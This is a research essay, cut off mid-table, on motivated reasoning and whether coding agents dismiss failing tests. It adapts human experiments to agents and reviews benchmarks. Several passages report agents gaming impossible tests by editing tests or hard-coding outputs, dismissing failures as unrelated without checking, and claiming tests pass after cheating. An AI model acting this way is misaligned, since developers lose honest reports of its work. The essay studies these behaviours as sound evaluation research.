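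*Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) applies the criticism to a common design, in which everyone reads about the same study but the researchers vary its result. A result that people dislike politically usually also contradicts what they think is true. The experiment changes both at once, so it cannot show that the dislike caused a harsher judgement. Varying whether a test passes or fails has the same weakness for coding agents, because a failing test is both inconvenient and informative.

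In defence of the older research, Ditto and colleagues (2019) write that they carefully selected the studies least open to a Bayesian explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople regard those studies as demonstrations of bias. Selecting studies this way is a reasonable defence if it succeeded. The appeal to general opinion is weaker, because people can agree that a judgement looks biased without knowing what caused it.

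Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, shows that the difficulty is not limited to a few poor designs. He considers people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. In a natural model of such people, each has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person who lacks that second wish and starts with different prior beliefs, but who would hold the same beliefs after seeing any evidence.

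In the thousand test runs, suppose an agent's honest confidence in its code is 80%, but it gives every case with correct code 4.75 times its proper weight because correct code would let it finish. Among the failures, the 36 cases with a wrong test and correct code now count as 171. The failures with wrong code keep their weights, 171 for those with a correct test and 9 for those with a wrong test. The agent's suspicion of the test is therefore 180 out of 351, or 51%, exactly the same as that of an agent with no motive and 95% confidence in its code. The two agents' suspicions also match after a pass, at about 0.5%, so no set of passes and failures would distinguish the two agents.

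Little also warns that showing an unbiased person could have formed the same beliefs is not meaningful evidence that the actual person was unbiased. Similarly, a developer cannot clear an agent of motivated dismissal just by pointing out that it was very sure of its code. The agent may have been so sure because correct code would spare it further work.

Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* (2024) that scholars now mostly agree an experiment has to manipulate the motive itself, though he argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. Payoff variation is meant to do this for coding agents, since an overconfident agent without a motive should reach the same verdict whether or not it is rewarded for rejecting the test.

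### Measured beliefs and decisive evidence

Researchers can also account for prior beliefs by measuring them. Before an agent runs a test, they could ask it how likely the code is to be correct and the test to be valid, then work out what it should believe after a failure and compare that with what it does believe. *Bayesian or biased?* made this kind of comparison for people's political beliefs, and found that those who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the unbiased benchmark. With a coding agent, researchers can also compare its stated confidence with how often its code is correct, to measure overconfidence directly. If an agent says it is 80% confident in its code, is right 80% of the time, and still gives a failing test a 51% chance of being wrong, overconfidence in its code cannot explain why that figure is higher than it should be.

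Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that knowing a person's beliefs before and after is not enough, because the right change also depends on how the person interprets the information. In the worked case, an agent that thought valid tests caught only half of all faulty code, instead of 90%, should end with a 32% suspicion of the test instead of 21%. The researcher would also have to ask the agent for that estimate, and trust that the agent bases its verdicts on the numbers it states.

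Another option is to give the agent the numbers, for instance that five tests in every hundred are wrong, so that there is one correct answer. Little and Nunnari report that people in experiments of this kind generally adjust their beliefs in the right direction but not by the right amount. Language models may do worse, since the models in Guo and colleagues' study of hints responded only weakly to a stated accuracy. An agent with no motive to dismiss the test could therefore still miss the correct answer because it is poor at using probabilities.

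A 2015 post by the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values affect their reading of evidence, points towards using issues that are new to everyone. People have no meaningful prior beliefs to defend on such issues, so a systematic difference between political groups would point to their predispositions. It is hard to find an equivalent for coding agents, because an agent can have a view on how often programs or tests are wrong even if it has never seen the program in front of it.

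In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment that made the prior irrelevant. He asked people for a number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source that might be honest or lying then told them the answer was higher or lower than that number. Given their beliefs, both kinds of source were equally likely to send either message, so the message gave them no reason to change their trust in the source. People still placed more trust in messages that suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime and climate change.

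The same could work for tests. A researcher could give an agent code that it considers 50% likely to be correct, along with either a perfect test or a reversed one that fails correct code and passes faulty code. By the agent's own estimate, both kinds of test would be equally likely to fail, so a failure would not be evidence of which kind it had. If the agent still trusted the test less after a failure, the failure would not justify the loss of trust. It would be hard to find code that the agent is evenly divided about, and to keep the agent from working out whether the code is correct by reading it.

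Little and Nunnari's own solution is to vary when people learn something that might give them a motive, since Bayes' rule gives the same final belief whatever order the evidence comes in. In one experiment, people learned which party supported a proposal, and the order made no detectable difference. In the other, people had to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the relevant information, those arguing for the proposal were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Similarly, a coding agent could be told, before or after it examines a test, what it would gain by dismissing it. But order can affect what people remember even without a motive, as Little and Nunnari acknowledge, and the same may be true of language models.

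The last remedy is to provide evidence that settles whether the test is valid, whatever the agent believed beforehand. For the doubling function f, the specification alone shows that a test expecting f(2) to be 4 is valid. An agent that is 99% sure of its code should still accept the test. If the agent accepts the test when the code passes and rejects it when the code fails, a reasonable prior belief about the code doesn't explain the difference, although careless reading might.

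A motive may have little effect on how an agent judges tests this clear, so the agent could judge all of them correctly and still favour itself on ambiguous ones. People, however, can make self-serving errors even on clear questions. Little and Nunnari cite research by Exley and Kessler (2024) in which people made mistakes in basic addition when the mistakes led to more pleasant beliefs.

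## Does the verdict on a test change when only its result changes?

The most direct way to look for motivated dismissal is to show an agent the same specification and test with either a passing or a failing run, and ask each time whether the test is valid. No published experiment on language models appears to have done exactly this. Psychologists and economists have run similar experiments on people, and *FeatureArc* counted what coding agents wrote about failing tests they left unresolved.

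### An unwelcome result from a saliva test

In 1992, the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez published an experiment in which everyone saw the same test result, but it was bad news for only some of them. *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, a post on the research blog Decision Science News, quotes Dan Gilbert's summary of the experiment. Ditto and Lopez told people that a saliva test would show whether they had a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that green meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper that never changed colour, so the first group got good news and the second group bad news.

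The people who got bad news took longer to accept the result, were more likely to test themselves again, and rated the test as less accurate.

Repeating a test only after an unwelcome result can bias the conclusion, even if the person reads every result fairly. If a coding agent has a flaky test that passes half the time, and reruns it up to three times after a failure but never after a pass, it will finish on a pass in 15 cases out of 16. In a review of motivated reasoning, Kunda (1990) argues that people who want a particular conclusion choose the beliefs and strategies that seem most likely to lead to it. But people who want to be accurate also put in more effort, so extra checking alone is not a sign of motive. An experiment on agents should at least record how often they rerun failing and passing tests, because the final verdict would not reveal this habit.

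Ditto and Lopez's result also has an innocent explanation. Most people expect to be healthy, so they have some reason to doubt a test result that suggests they aren't, just as an agent that trusts its code has some reason to doubt a test that the code fails.

### The same test, about oneself or somebody else

In *Self-Other Asymmetries in the Perceived Validity of the Implicit Association Test*, Mendonça, Mata and Vohs (2019) tried to separate what people want from what they expect. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and names with two keys. If somebody is faster when "White" shares a key with "pleasant" than when "Black" does, psychologists interpret the difference as an unconscious preference for White people. Many people would find that result unwelcome, but they could also doubt it in good faith, because researchers disagree about whether the test measures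 what it is meant to.

In four experiments, the researchers varied whether a test result was desirable and whether it described the participant or other people, then asked how valid the test was. People considered a desirable result more valid when it was about themselves than when it was about others, and the pattern reversed for undesirable results. In a fifth experiment, the same difference affected what people thought of using the test to choose employees, so it could influence what they would do with the test as well as how they rated it.

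A low opinion of the test can't explain this, because it would apply equally to other people's results. Expectations could, since people tend to think others are more prejudiced than they are themselves. So in a sixth experiment, Mendonça and colleagues gave people results either better or worse than they had expected. If only expectations mattered, people should find a result better than expected no more credible than one worse by the same amount. The researchers concluded that motivation also played a part.

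This is stronger evidence than the saliva test, but two results can be equally far from a person's best guess without being equally surprising. Someone who expects to show a slight bias might think it quite possible that they have none and almost impossible that they have twice as much. They would then have good reason to find the worse result less credible.

### Messages that carry no information

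Thaler avoided this problem by using messages that said only whether the true answer was above or below a person's own middle guess, which gave an unbiased person no reason to change their trust in the source. One question gave the 2008 US rate of murder and manslaughter, 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Thaler assumed that Republicans would prefer a higher answer and Democrats a lower one. People rated the chance that the message came from the honest source rather than the lying one, and more accurate ratings improved their odds of winning a $10 bonus.

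Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one of the two parties. They gave 7,902 ratings on political questions. On average, they thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be truthful if it favoured their party than if it did not, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The difference was clear on eight of the nine political topics, and larger among people with stronger party preferences. Thaler also included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted messages about these 3.7 points less than favourable political messages and 4.8 points more than unfavourable ones. They seem to have been too trusting of good news as well as too suspicious of bad news.

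Participants might have been expressing loyalty to a party instead of what they believed. To check, Thaler asked half of them for a second guess after the message. They were more likely to revise their guess in their party's favour, which an unbiased person would have had no reason to do, because the first guess would already have expressed any loyalty. People may also have guessed carelessly at first, then thought again when they saw the message and moved towards their party's answer. This is harder to rule out, but Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about favourable messages (14.6 seconds) than unfavourable ones (14.8 seconds). A replication with new participants a year later confirmed the main results.

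Earlier experiments had used informative messages, and their results were mixed. Thaler lists three that found people responded more to good news than to bad, and five that did not. People in such experiments usually respond too weakly to any information, which can hide a smaller effect of motive. A test result is also informative, so a researcher who only compares verdicts after passes and failures may have the same problem.

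With coding agents, a researcher could use running time instead of looking for code that the agent is evenly divided about. The researcher would ask the agent for a time that its program is equally likely to beat or miss, use that time as the limit in a performance test, and tell the agent that the timer might be reversed, passing slow programs and failing fast ones. As with Thaler's messages, the result should not change an unbiased agent's trust in the timer. The researcher would have to prevent the agent from timing the program itself, and should ask for its estimate twice before showing any result, in case the first answer was careless.

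### A protocol for coding agents

A more ordinary version of outcome variation would use tests of whether code is correct. In this proposed protocol, the agent receives a specification, a test and some code, and the researcher varies only what the agent learns about the test run. The last column shows how strongly an unbiased agent would suspect the test in the earlier worked case, where it was 80% sure of the code and 95% sure of the test.

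| Version | What the agent learns | Unbiased suspicion of the test |
|---|---|---|
| No result | nothing about any run | 5% |
| Pass | the code passed the test | about 0.6% |
| Failure | the code failed the test | about 21% |

The researcher asks the agent the same question every time: how likely is it that this test correctly checks what the specification requires? The agent should answer with a probability, because a yes or no can hide or exaggerate a change in its suspicion. The researcher should ask before the agent starts any repairs, because repairs would give it new evidence about the test.

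The agent also needs a task to finish, with the same instructions in all three versions. If the researcher only shows it a log and asks for an opinion, a failure makes no extra work for the agent, so it may have no motive to dismiss the test. The test of f is probably too easy to judge, so it would be better to use a test whose validity is less obvious, like the Django test with old and new option names.

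Each run should start in a new conversation. An agent with no record of the earlier conversations can judge the same test in all three versions, whereas a person would remember their first verdict.

The number of runs the experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose an agent should reject a failing test in 21% of runs but rejects it in 31%. A researcher would need about 300 runs of each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between them. But repeating one test hundreds of times only shows how the agent treats that test, so the researcher also needs many different tests.

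The version with no result shows whether failures raise the agent's suspicion, passes lower it, or both. It also allows a check that does not require the researcher to know how good the code is. In this version, the researcher also asks how likely the test is to fail, and then calculates

average suspicion = P(failure) × suspicion after a failure + P(pass) × suspicion after a pass

For an unbiased agent, this average must equal its suspicion before it saw any result. In the worked case, the test was wrong in 45 of the 216 failures and 5 of the 784 passes, for a total of 50 in 1,000, or the original 5%. An agent overconfident in its code also satisfies the rule, because it expects fewer failures.

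The motivated agent from the earlier example would break this rule if it began to favour its code only after seeing the result. Before the run, it would honestly expect 216 failures in 1,000. Afterwards, its suspicion of the test would be 51% if the test failed and about 0.5% if it passed. Weighted by how often the agent expected each result, the average is 11.5%, more than twice its initial suspicion.

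The check would miss an agent that favoured its code from the beginning, because the motive would already have affected the agent's first estimates. It could also wrongly implicate an agent that overreacts to every failure, including failures that have no bad consequences for it. Still, it can separate ordinary overconfidence from some kinds of motive, which simply comparing passes and failures can't do.

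### Forged logs and real failures

The researcher also has to decide how to produce a pass and a failure from the same test. The simplest way is to forge the log of the run. Another is to change the code so that the test really fails. For some tests, the researcher can compromise by keeping the code the same and changing the inputs.

| Source of the result | What is the same after a pass and a failure | Main cost in realism |
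|---|---|---|
| Forged log | specification, test and code | the log can contradict the code, and a rerun can expose it |
| Altered code | specification and test | the agent reads different code in the two versions |
| Different random inputs | specification, test and code | only some tests choose their inputs at random |

Suppose the code for f correctly doubles its input, but a forged log shows that f(2) returned 3. An agent that reads the code can see that the log doesn't match it. The agent might suggest that the test is flaky or the testing software is broken, and the researcher would then count a reasonable answer as a dismissal. The agent might also realise that somebody staged the failure. Hiding the code and taking away the agent's ability to run tests would prevent both problems, but the agent would then be commenting on a document instead of doing its usual work.

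If the researcher alters the code, the failure is real and the agent can investigate it as it normally would. For example, the researcher could make f add one to its input, so that f(2) returns 3. But the agent can then see the mistake in the code, which is good evidence that the test is right. Putting the mistake in a compiled library that the agent can run but not easily read would make it less obvious, though an agent that tried a few inputs could still find it.

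A test with random inputs can give different results on the same code, so neither log has to be forged. Suppose f doubles positive numbers correctly but mishandles negative ones, and the test tries five random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. The code passes with a seed that gives five positive numbers and fails with a seed that gives a negative one. Both logs are genuine, and the agent will get the same result if it reruns the test with the same seed. The failing log does show the agent an input that the code gets wrong, but real failures often provide that kind of evidence.

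Forged logs take the least work to produce, so they make sense for a first experiment with many repetitions. Altered code would be a good second step because its main flaw biases the result in the opposite direction. A forged failure can give the agent an honest reason to doubt the test, whereas a visible mistake in the code gives it a reason to trust the test. If agents still judged failing tests too harshly when the code was visibly wrong, a forged log could not be the reason.

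### How agents explain the failures they leave behind

The benchmark *FeatureArc* recorded how agents dealt with failures in tests they had chosen to run, but it did not vary the test results. It gave ten agents 73 tasks, each of which involved extending a software feature over two to ten stages. One task began with a command that starts a job, then required a command that also waits for the job to finish, and then support for files. At each stage, the agent received only the next specification and continued from its own earlier code, without learning whether that code had passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

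Ten agents each attempted 263 stages, for a total of 2,630 attempts. In 367 of these, the last test the agent ran failed. The agent claimed that the failure was unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of those cases (87.5%), but it had checked only 23 of the 321 by running the same test on the code as it stood at the start of the stage. Hunyuan 4 Preview, a model from Tencent, whose researchers led the study, made such a claim in 44 of its 46 cases and checked it in 5.

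The 87.5% covers only the 367 stages that ended on a failure, so it does not measure the chance that an agent will dismiss a failing test. An agent that accepts a failure usually keeps working until the test passes, which removes its stage from the count. The remaining stages are mostly those in which the agent found some reason to stop. The count also leaves out many cases in which an agent decides that its own test is wrong, because it can correct or delete the test and finish on a pass.

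The figure for checking, 23 out of 321, is more revealing, because running a test on the starting code is usually a small job compared with building the feature. Each agent also had up to four hours per stage. Even if the test fails on the starting code, the agent may still be at fault, because after the first stage that code includes the agent's own earlier work. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of the failures in later ones.

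These counts depend on labels from three language models, which read the transcripts separately using the same written definitions. The models had to cite evidence for each label, and they described the agents' behaviour before seeing the hidden test results. The majority decided each label, and the first author settled cases where all three disagreed. To check the labels, the first author also labelled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers. In 165 of them, the author and the models agreed on why the agent had stopped. They agreed on the evidence for a dismissal in 41 of the 44 cases where both identified one.

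That is good agreement, although the only human judge was an author and one of the three models, Hunyuan 4 Preview, was also among the agents under test. Small labeling errors also matter more when the event is rare. If the evidence labels were wrong in 3 of every 44 dismissals, and every error marked a checked dismissal as unchecked, the number of checked dismissals would rise from 23 to about 45. That is still only 14% of the 321, so the conclusion that agents rarely check these claims seems safe.

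It is less clear how often the claims were true. Stages that ended on a failing test still passed the hidden tests for new behaviour 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for stages that ended on a pass. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the gap shrank from 7.5 points to 5. Many of the remaining failures may therefore have been unrelated to the new feature, as the agents claimed. But the hidden tests can't confirm individual dismissals. An agent could build the feature correctly but wrongly dismiss a failure elsewhere in the program, or correctly dismiss an unrelated failure but get the feature wrong for another reason.

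Agents also trusted passing tests too much. In 239 stages, the code failed the hidden tests even though the agent's checks had covered everything the specification asked for and ended on a pass, and no earlier failed stage could explain the failure. The first author examined 60 of these stages. In 46, the first requirement that the code violated was stated in the specifications or followed from them. In the other 14, it followed from the code the agent had started with. The agents could therefore have found these mistakes, but a passing test did not prompt them to look.

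A motivated agent would accept passes and dismiss failures without checking either, because doing so lets it finish sooner. A hasty agent with no preference between the two results would do the same. Agents noticed an error from an earlier failed stage in only 50 cases, but they repaired it in 34 of them, which is slight evidence against a simple wish to avoid work. Those errors may have been easy to fix or unusually obvious.

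The benchmark therefore provides good evidence of unchecked dismissal, but not of its cause. To start looking for the cause, researchers with the saved files could run each dismissed test on the starting code to find out how many of the unchecked claims were true. They could then restart the agent from just before its last test run, show it a pass, a failure or no result, and ask whether the test was valid. The agent would still have its tools and an unfinished task, so a failure would mean more work, as it did in the original run.

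## Does the verdict follow the evidence when the test really is wrong?

Correctness variation changes whether a test agrees with the specification. The researcher takes a valid test, makes a copy that contradicts the specification, and checks whether the agent accepts the valid test and objects to the altered copy. *ImpossibleBench*, from October 2025, comes close to this with coding agents, but it records only whether the agent passes the wrong test, not whether the agent considers the test wrong.

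### Making a test wrong on purpose

Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 change tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI later audited. A one-off change replaces a single expected value, so a test that expected f(2) to be 4 now expects 5. A conflicting change keeps the original check and adds one that contradicts it, so f(2) has to be both 4 and 5. Each kind of change produced 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks.

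An agent can notice a one-off change only by comparing the test with the specification, while a conflicting change contradicts the rest of the test file. An agent that misunderstands the task might pass a one-off test by mistake, but no ordinary function can pass conflicting tests, because it would have to return both 4 and 5 for the same input.

The agents could read and edit the tests, although their instructions forbade editing. They could submit up to ten times and learned after each submission which tests had failed. The instructions also gave the specification priority over the tests, so the researchers counted every pass as a violation of the specification.

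That rule assumes that no correct solution can pass an altered test. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered test on the project's own solution and on the unrepaired code, and discarded it if either one passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

The check shows that one correct solution fails the altered test, but other correct solutions might pass it. One of the paper's examples comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. According to the specification, the error should be about a missing attribute, *random_attr*, instead of *prop*, the property that uses it. The altered test requires the error message to match both names. The project's solution fails, but a message that mentioned both names would pass, arguably without breaking the specification.

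Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, examined 349 SWE-bench tasks with one-off changes in the same style. In 51 of them, the altered check tested behaviour that the problem description didn't specify. For example, one description was about joining matrices with no rows or columns, but the altered test changed an entry in the product of two matrices from 6 to 8. Returning 8 is mathematically wrong, but it doesn't contradict the description. Such cases are too few to explain pass rates above 50%, but they mean that a pass is not always the clear violation the benchmark assumes.

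### Results from 2025 and 2026

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents in the study passed either by editing the tests or by writing code that produced whatever output the tests required.

Honest misunderstanding could explain part of the gap between 76% and 54%, because one-off changes are harder to notice and easier to satisfy by mistake. It could also be that contradictory checks are technically harder to get past. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the 54% itself, because an agent that makes f return 4 on the first call and 5 on the second has evidently noticed that the tests demand both.

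Newer models differ sharply in how often they cheat. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave each model 20 impossible coding tasks under six combinations of pressure and oversight, for 120 runs per model. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their combined 240 runs, and they reported the contradictory test in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs. Biyani and Dvijotham report a similar figure for the same model, 81% on SWE-bench.

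In the study, the models also responded to 200 written dilemmas about taking a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol and both Claude models rejected the shortcut every time. Their answers therefore did not indicate that one of them would cheat in most of its coding runs and the other two in none.

The three models that cheated did so in 264 runs and clearly explained the conflict to the user in 72 of them (27%). In those 72, the agent judged the test correctly even though it cheated. The other 192 are ambiguous, because the agent may have missed the conflict or seen it and not reported it. As *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* points out, an agent that cheats and then reports that all tests pass is not making a false statement in the narrow sense.

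### Could the agents see the conflict?

Two further experiments by Zhong and colleagues help distinguish agents that could not see a conflict from agents that could see it but had little reason to report it.

In one experiment, researchers varied the instructions for the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. In the loosest version, they told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests. In a slightly stricter version, they left out the demand to pass. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 passed more than 85% of the tasks with either version. In the strictest version, they told the agent to examine the tests critically and, if any were flawed, to stop and explain the problem instead of adapting the code to fit. GPT-5's pass rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

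GPT-5 could therefore probably see nearly all of these conflicts when instructed to look. Under the loose wording, it may have noticed the contradiction and worked around it, or it may never have considered whether the tests were sound. The loosest wording also contained two incompatible requests, so an agent that passed the tests was at least obeying one of them. But the rate stayed above 85% without the demand to pass, so that demand can't be the whole explanation.

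The strict wording makes the agent look harder, suggests that the tests may be flawed, and makes stopping an acceptable way to finish. Only the last of these changes what the agent gains. An agent with no motive could do much better simply because somebody told it to check.

The wording of the instructions mattered less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5 passed 54% of the conflicting tasks with strict instructions and 66% with looser ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and 55%. One possible reason is that the conflicts are harder to find in a large project. Another is that stopping did not end the task, because the agent received the failure report and another turn when a submission failed.

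In the other experiment, an agent that found an error in the task could submit a fixed phrase asking for a human, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

This is close to payoff variation, because the specification, tests and starting code stayed the same while reporting a flaw became a quick way to finish. The fall of 45 percentage points is hard to explain if GPT-5 could not detect the conflicts. The researchers also found only a small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. An agent that reported flaws just to escape difficult tasks should have abandoned many of those too.

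The agent also learns from the exit that tasks may contain errors, which gives it a reason to look for them. A better control would include this warning in both versions and ask for the same report, but end the run after the report in only one. If agents still reported far more flaws when reporting ended the run, the warning could not explain the difference.

Claude Opus 4.1 may have responded less because it missed more of the conflicts, as it perhaps did in the "backward compatibility" transcript. Or it may have noticed them and preferred to fix the test. The Claude models passed conflicting SWE-bench tasks mainly by editing tests, in more than 79% of the cases the researchers classified. An agent that deletes the contradictory check has correctly judged that the test is wrong and then broken a rule, so its pass is not evidence that it misjudged the test.

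Agents also passed the altered versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard ones. This is only weak evidence against confusion as the main cause. Confusion would seem more likely to produce the opposite pattern, but an agent that leaves the tests alone still has to satisfy all the unaltered checks, which is harder when the task is hard.

### Recording the verdict as well as the action

The pass rate can be the same for agents with opposite opinions of a test. Suppose the altered test of f expects 5.

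| Verdict on the wrong test | What the agent does | Score in *ImpossibleBench* |
|---|---|---|
| wrong | reports the problem and stops | no violation |
| wrong | edits the test until it passes | violation |
| valid | changes the correct code to return 5 | violation |
| valid | tries to satisfy the test and fails | no violation |

A full probe would ask for the validity verdict directly, before the agent changes anything. It would also need valid tests, because an agent that called every test wrong would have a perfect record on altered ones. The researcher can then calculate two rates:

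hit rate = wrong tests that the agent calls wrong ÷ all wrong tests

false alarm rate = valid tests that the agent calls wrong ÷ all valid tests

Zhong and colleagues did run the agents on the original tasks, but measured how many they completed, which limits the false-alarm rate only indirectly. Under the strictest wording, an agent that wrongly judged valid tests to be flawed should have stopped and left those tasks unfinished, yet this wording did not change scores on the original LiveCodeBench by a statistically significant amount. With 103 tasks, however, the comparison could easily miss a drop of several percentage points.

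The unaltered tests need checking too. OpenAI's audit found defects in at least 16% of SWE-bench Verified, so some objections counted as false alarms would be correct. It would be safer to use only tests that engineers have already examined and found sound.

Changing whether a test is correct usually also changes whether it passes. Suppose f(2) should return 4. Working code passes a test that expects 4 and fails one that expects 5, so an agent might reject the second test only because it failed, without looking at the expected value. The researcher can avoid this by using faulty code that returns 3, so that both tests fail and only the expected value differs. An agent that follows the evidence should then accept the test that expects 4 and reject the one that expects 5, while an agent that dismisses every failure would reject both.

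### Judgement with nothing at stake

An agent that misjudges a test by honest mistake should make the same mistake when it has nothing to gain, so researchers need to know how well models judge tests when they have no task to finish.

The most direct evidence is a comparison that Biyani and Dvijotham ran for another purpose. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a problem description, the project's code and its tests, and asked whether the tests were compatible with the description. The model could run the code but had nothing to repair, and each verdict was the majority of five answers. It found a conflict in 60.2% of the tasks with altered tests and in 2.3% of the originals. Its verdicts depended heavily on whether the test was correct, but it still missed about 40% of the altered tests. Even if it missed all 51 altered tests that went beyond the description, it caught only about 70% of the rest.

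Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating may therefore begin with a failure to detect the conflict, but probably not all of it. If the model cheats in 81% of such tasks and can detect the conflict in 60%, then it does both in at least 41%. This assumes that both figures describe the same tasks and that the model detects as much while working as while judging, neither of which is certain.

Models are much worse at reviewing finished code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions*, Cuadron and Gupta had ten models judge whether code, rather than a test, was correct. The same ten models had written the code. Each contributed 109 pairs, with each pair containing a wrong implementation it had submitted as finished and a correct one from another of its attempts at the same programming request. Hidden tests determined which was which. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, could write and run their own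 tests, and had to accept the code, reject it or abstain. Each reviewer judged all 2,180 implementations.

The researchers summarised each reviewer's discrimination with a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of wrong code rejected + share of correct code accepted − 1

A reviewer that guesses at random has an expected J of 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. The table shows five of the ten reviewers.

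| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 |

GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra have the same J, although GLM-5.3 accepts nearly everything and GPT-6 Astra rejects more than half of all correct code. Reviews without a decision count as neither acceptance nor rejection, so the first two columns do not determine J exactly. If the researchers had shown only wrong code, GPT-6 Astra would have looked like a far better reviewer than GLM-5.3. An experiment that showed agents only wrong tests would have the same problem, because an agent that objects to most tests, right or wrong, would appear to have good judgement.

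These reviewers had no task of their own to finish, so a high rejection rate is not by itself a sign of convenience. A coding agent with GPT-6 Astra's habits might dismiss many valid tests without gaining anything. But a code reviewer expects faults in the code, and the same model could be more or less strict when judging a test.

The results for code also don't measure how well models judge tests. By the same formula, GPT-5.6 Sol's J for altered tests in Biyani and Dvijotham's comparison is 0.58, compared with 0.04 for GPT-5.6 on finished code. Combining five answers may have helped with the tests, but the kind of mistake probably matters more. Changing an expected value creates a contradiction in one place, whereas the wrong implementations contained faults that their authors had already missed.

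Models are also unreliable at a separate skill, telling what a specification requires. In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four coding agents to write checks from a written specification. (The benchmark is unrelated to *SpecGuard*, and this is a different Zhong from the one who worked on *ImpossibleBench*.) Each of the 291 tasks included a reference implementation, and the researchers told the agents to treat the specification as the standard. The researchers then ran the checks on code that satisfied the specification and code that violated it.

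The agents' checks caught the violation in 65% to 82% of tasks, but rejected at least one correct implementation in 15% to 27%. The paper calls these rejections false alarms, meaning that the agent wrote an invalid check, not that it called a valid test wrong. Still, an agent that checks for a requirement that isn't in the specification could presumably also object to someone else's test for leaving that requirement out.

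In another experiment, on 100 of the tasks, the researchers replaced the correct reference with the one that violated the specification, without telling the agents. Correct checks should then have failed on the reference. When one did, the agent had to decide whether the check or the code was wrong, which is nearly the same decision as whether to dismiss a failing test. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 almost always blamed the check, and their detection of violations fell from 66% to 33% and from 75% to 44%, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always blamed the code, and their detection hardly changed. But they also kept some invalid checks, and the share of tasks in which they rejected the correct implementation rose from 4% to 29% and from 15% to 41%, respectively.

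Neither habit looks like careful judgement of each failure. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 may simply trust code they are given as a reference. They seem unlikely to have been avoiding work, because the task asked only for checks, so blaming the code would have required no repair, while blaming the check meant rewriting it. An agent that trusts reference code in this way would also dismiss valid tests in ordinary work, and an observer could easily mistake that for a wish to finish early.

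Changes in the share of wrong answers can distort a measure of judgement, as happened in an earlier study. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 whether solutions to programming-contest problems were correct. Its accuracy on human solutions fell as the problems became harder. On its own solutions, accuracy rose again for the hardest problems, which the researchers took as a sign that the model could recognise its own mistakes. But most of its solutions to very hard problems are likely to be wrong, so a model that just said "wrong" more often on hard problems would show the same rise. Separate hit and false alarm rates would have distinguished the two explanations.

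Zhang and colleagues also found that when models wrote both the input and the expected output of a test, most of the tests were incorrect. They had the models write only the inputs and took the expected outputs from an official solution. Those models are old now, but a researcher who varies whether a test is correct still can't assume that a model-written test is valid and needs an independent way to check it.

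### Proving that a test contradicts the specification

Biyani and Dvijotham's *SpecGuard* tries to provide such a check through formal proof. It uses Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program called the kernel verifies proofs. The same model plays three roles.

The first agent reads the problem description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. The second translates the test's demands into Lean, with instructions not to judge or repair them. The third connects the two, by working out which input the test uses and comparing the specification's output with the value the test demands. If they disagree, Lean can certify the statement

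¬∃f: Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

which means that no program f satisfies both the formal specification and the formal test. Keeping the tests away from the first agent matters, because otherwise it might copy the test's mistake into the specification.

In one example, the description says that Django should print years as four digits with leading zeros, so the year 1 should appear as 0001, but the altered test expects 001. Once the translations exist, the proof is only a calculation. The Lean specification pads the number to four digits, producing 0001, and the kernel compares the two strings to complete the proof.

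The translation is the weak point because Lean can't check whether the formal specification means the same as the original description. Someone experienced with Lean examined 60 certificates for real conflicts and found that 52 were faithful, 2 were weak and 6 were spurious. In one case from the plotting library Matplotlib, the altered test required an error where the description called for none. The connecting code declared a disagreement without reading what the test required. The conclusion was right, but the proof would have succeeded whatever the test required.

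With GPT-5.6 Sol in all three roles, the method compares as follows with the same model's plain judgement.

| | Plain judgement | *SpecGuard* |
|---|---|---|
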